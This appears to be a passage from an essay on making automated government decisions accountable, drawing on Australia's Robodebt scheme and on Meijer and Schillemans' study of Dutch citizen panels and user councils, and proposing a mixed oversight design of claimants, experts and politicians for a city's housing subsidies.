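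The measure does not show whether officials rate leaders, citizens or experts highest, but Robodebt suggests why officials' opinions matter. Officials accepted the tribunal's formal authority and followed its orders in individual cases, but felt free to reject its reasoning.

Officials may also change their conduct because somebody might ask a question, even if hardly anyone does. Meijer and Schillemans, in *Fictional Citizens and Real Effects*, examined accountability to citizens in Dutch schools, hospitals, the Land Registry and the social security agency UWV. They interviewed 29 people and studied documents, mostly from 2004 to 2006. They cite a survey in which only 5 per cent of parents used online quality figures when choosing a school. School managers still tried to improve their scores, because bad results in a local newspaper could damage a school's reputation. Neither hospital in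 the study had received a complaint that mentioned published waiting times, but one had reorganised surgery to shorten its waiting lists.

Expected scrutiny can also encourage officials to improve the figures rather than the service. Meijer and Schillemans report that some hospitals selected easy-to-treat patients and refused those who needed complicated care. Similarly, a welfare office that expected questions about its processing times could handle simple claims first and leave people with irregular incomes waiting.

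UWV is the closest example of a standing body of benefit recipients. It began setting up client panels in 2002, and the one Meijer and Schillemans studied had 18 members who met the executive directors at least four times a year. One manager called the discussions a battlefield. The panel changed how the agency told people they would lose disability payments, and it helped managers understand how clients read their brochures. But it had very little influence on the agency's strategy, which depended mainly on the minister. Its members spent much of their time asking for stronger powers or debating political decisions the agency could not change.

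The panel had more influence when others were paying attention. Managers at UWV read its letters carefully because it also sent them to eight members of parliament, a newspaper and the minister. The Land Registry's user council also benefited from the ministry's attention. Managers often followed the council's suggestions to keep complaints from reaching the minister.

However, an influential panel can still represent some users much better than others. That council consisted largely of notaries, businesses and local governments that used the registry regularly and preferred stable fees to lower ones. Someone who buys one house in twenty years might have wanted lower fees. Homeowners had a voice on the council, but professional users had more reason to attend and more to say.

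Meijer and Schillemans set a fairly demanding standard for direct influence, requiring two independent interviewees and documentary evidence to point to the same decision. But their study was small and exploratory, and none of the panels oversaw AI. It is good evidence that a citizens' panel can affect an agency without formal sanctions, but weaker evidence of how often panels do so or whether they could detect a fault in an automated system.

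### Combining experts, citizens and politicians

In 2017 Australia had most of the parts of a mixed arrangement, but they did not work together. ACOSS was asking the right question, government lawyers had already written down much of the answer, and ministers had the power to act. The lawyers' warning did not reach the public, however, and ministers wanted the scheme to continue. Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations would connect these parts better:

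- Departments would publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them.
- A new or existing body would audit automated decisions for fairness and ease of use as well as technical faults.
- A reference group would tell the government about the experiences of people on income support.
- Officials would have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman's investigations.
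- The tribunal's successor would publish important first-level decisions on social security.

In November 2023 the government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out those on the budget process and responses to the Ombudsman. But in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), Kate Chaney, an independent MP, was still calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions.

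A city could divide the work similarly for its housing subsidies. A claimants' panel would collect complaints and might notice that many came from people who had recently changed jobs. It would report the pattern to statisticians and welfare lawyers, who would have a legal right to inspect the data and so would not have to rely on the housing office's explanation. These experts would publish how many people the office had underpaid and why. The claimants could question the head of the office in public, and the council would have 60 days to decide on back payments and changes to the system.

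UWV's panel shows that benefit recipients can raise practical problems, and comparing the Ombudsman with the Royal Commission shows how much an investigator gains from full access to documents and witnesses. The evidence is weakest for the council's role in this design. A deadline can make politicians respond, but those who bought the system may still refuse to admit that it is faulty. Claimants in Australia had to go to court, so a city that adopted this design would need to keep that route open, as the three-party model of Metcalf and colleagues does.

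Adding account holders can also let the office choose which one to believe. Australian ministers used the Ombudsman's favourable report to dismiss a Senate committee's criticism. If the statisticians clear the city's subsidy system, the claimants' panel should be able to see how they reached their conclusion and ask for a second opinion. Otherwise a mistaken report could make it harder for the woman who lost €150 a month to get anyone to listen.
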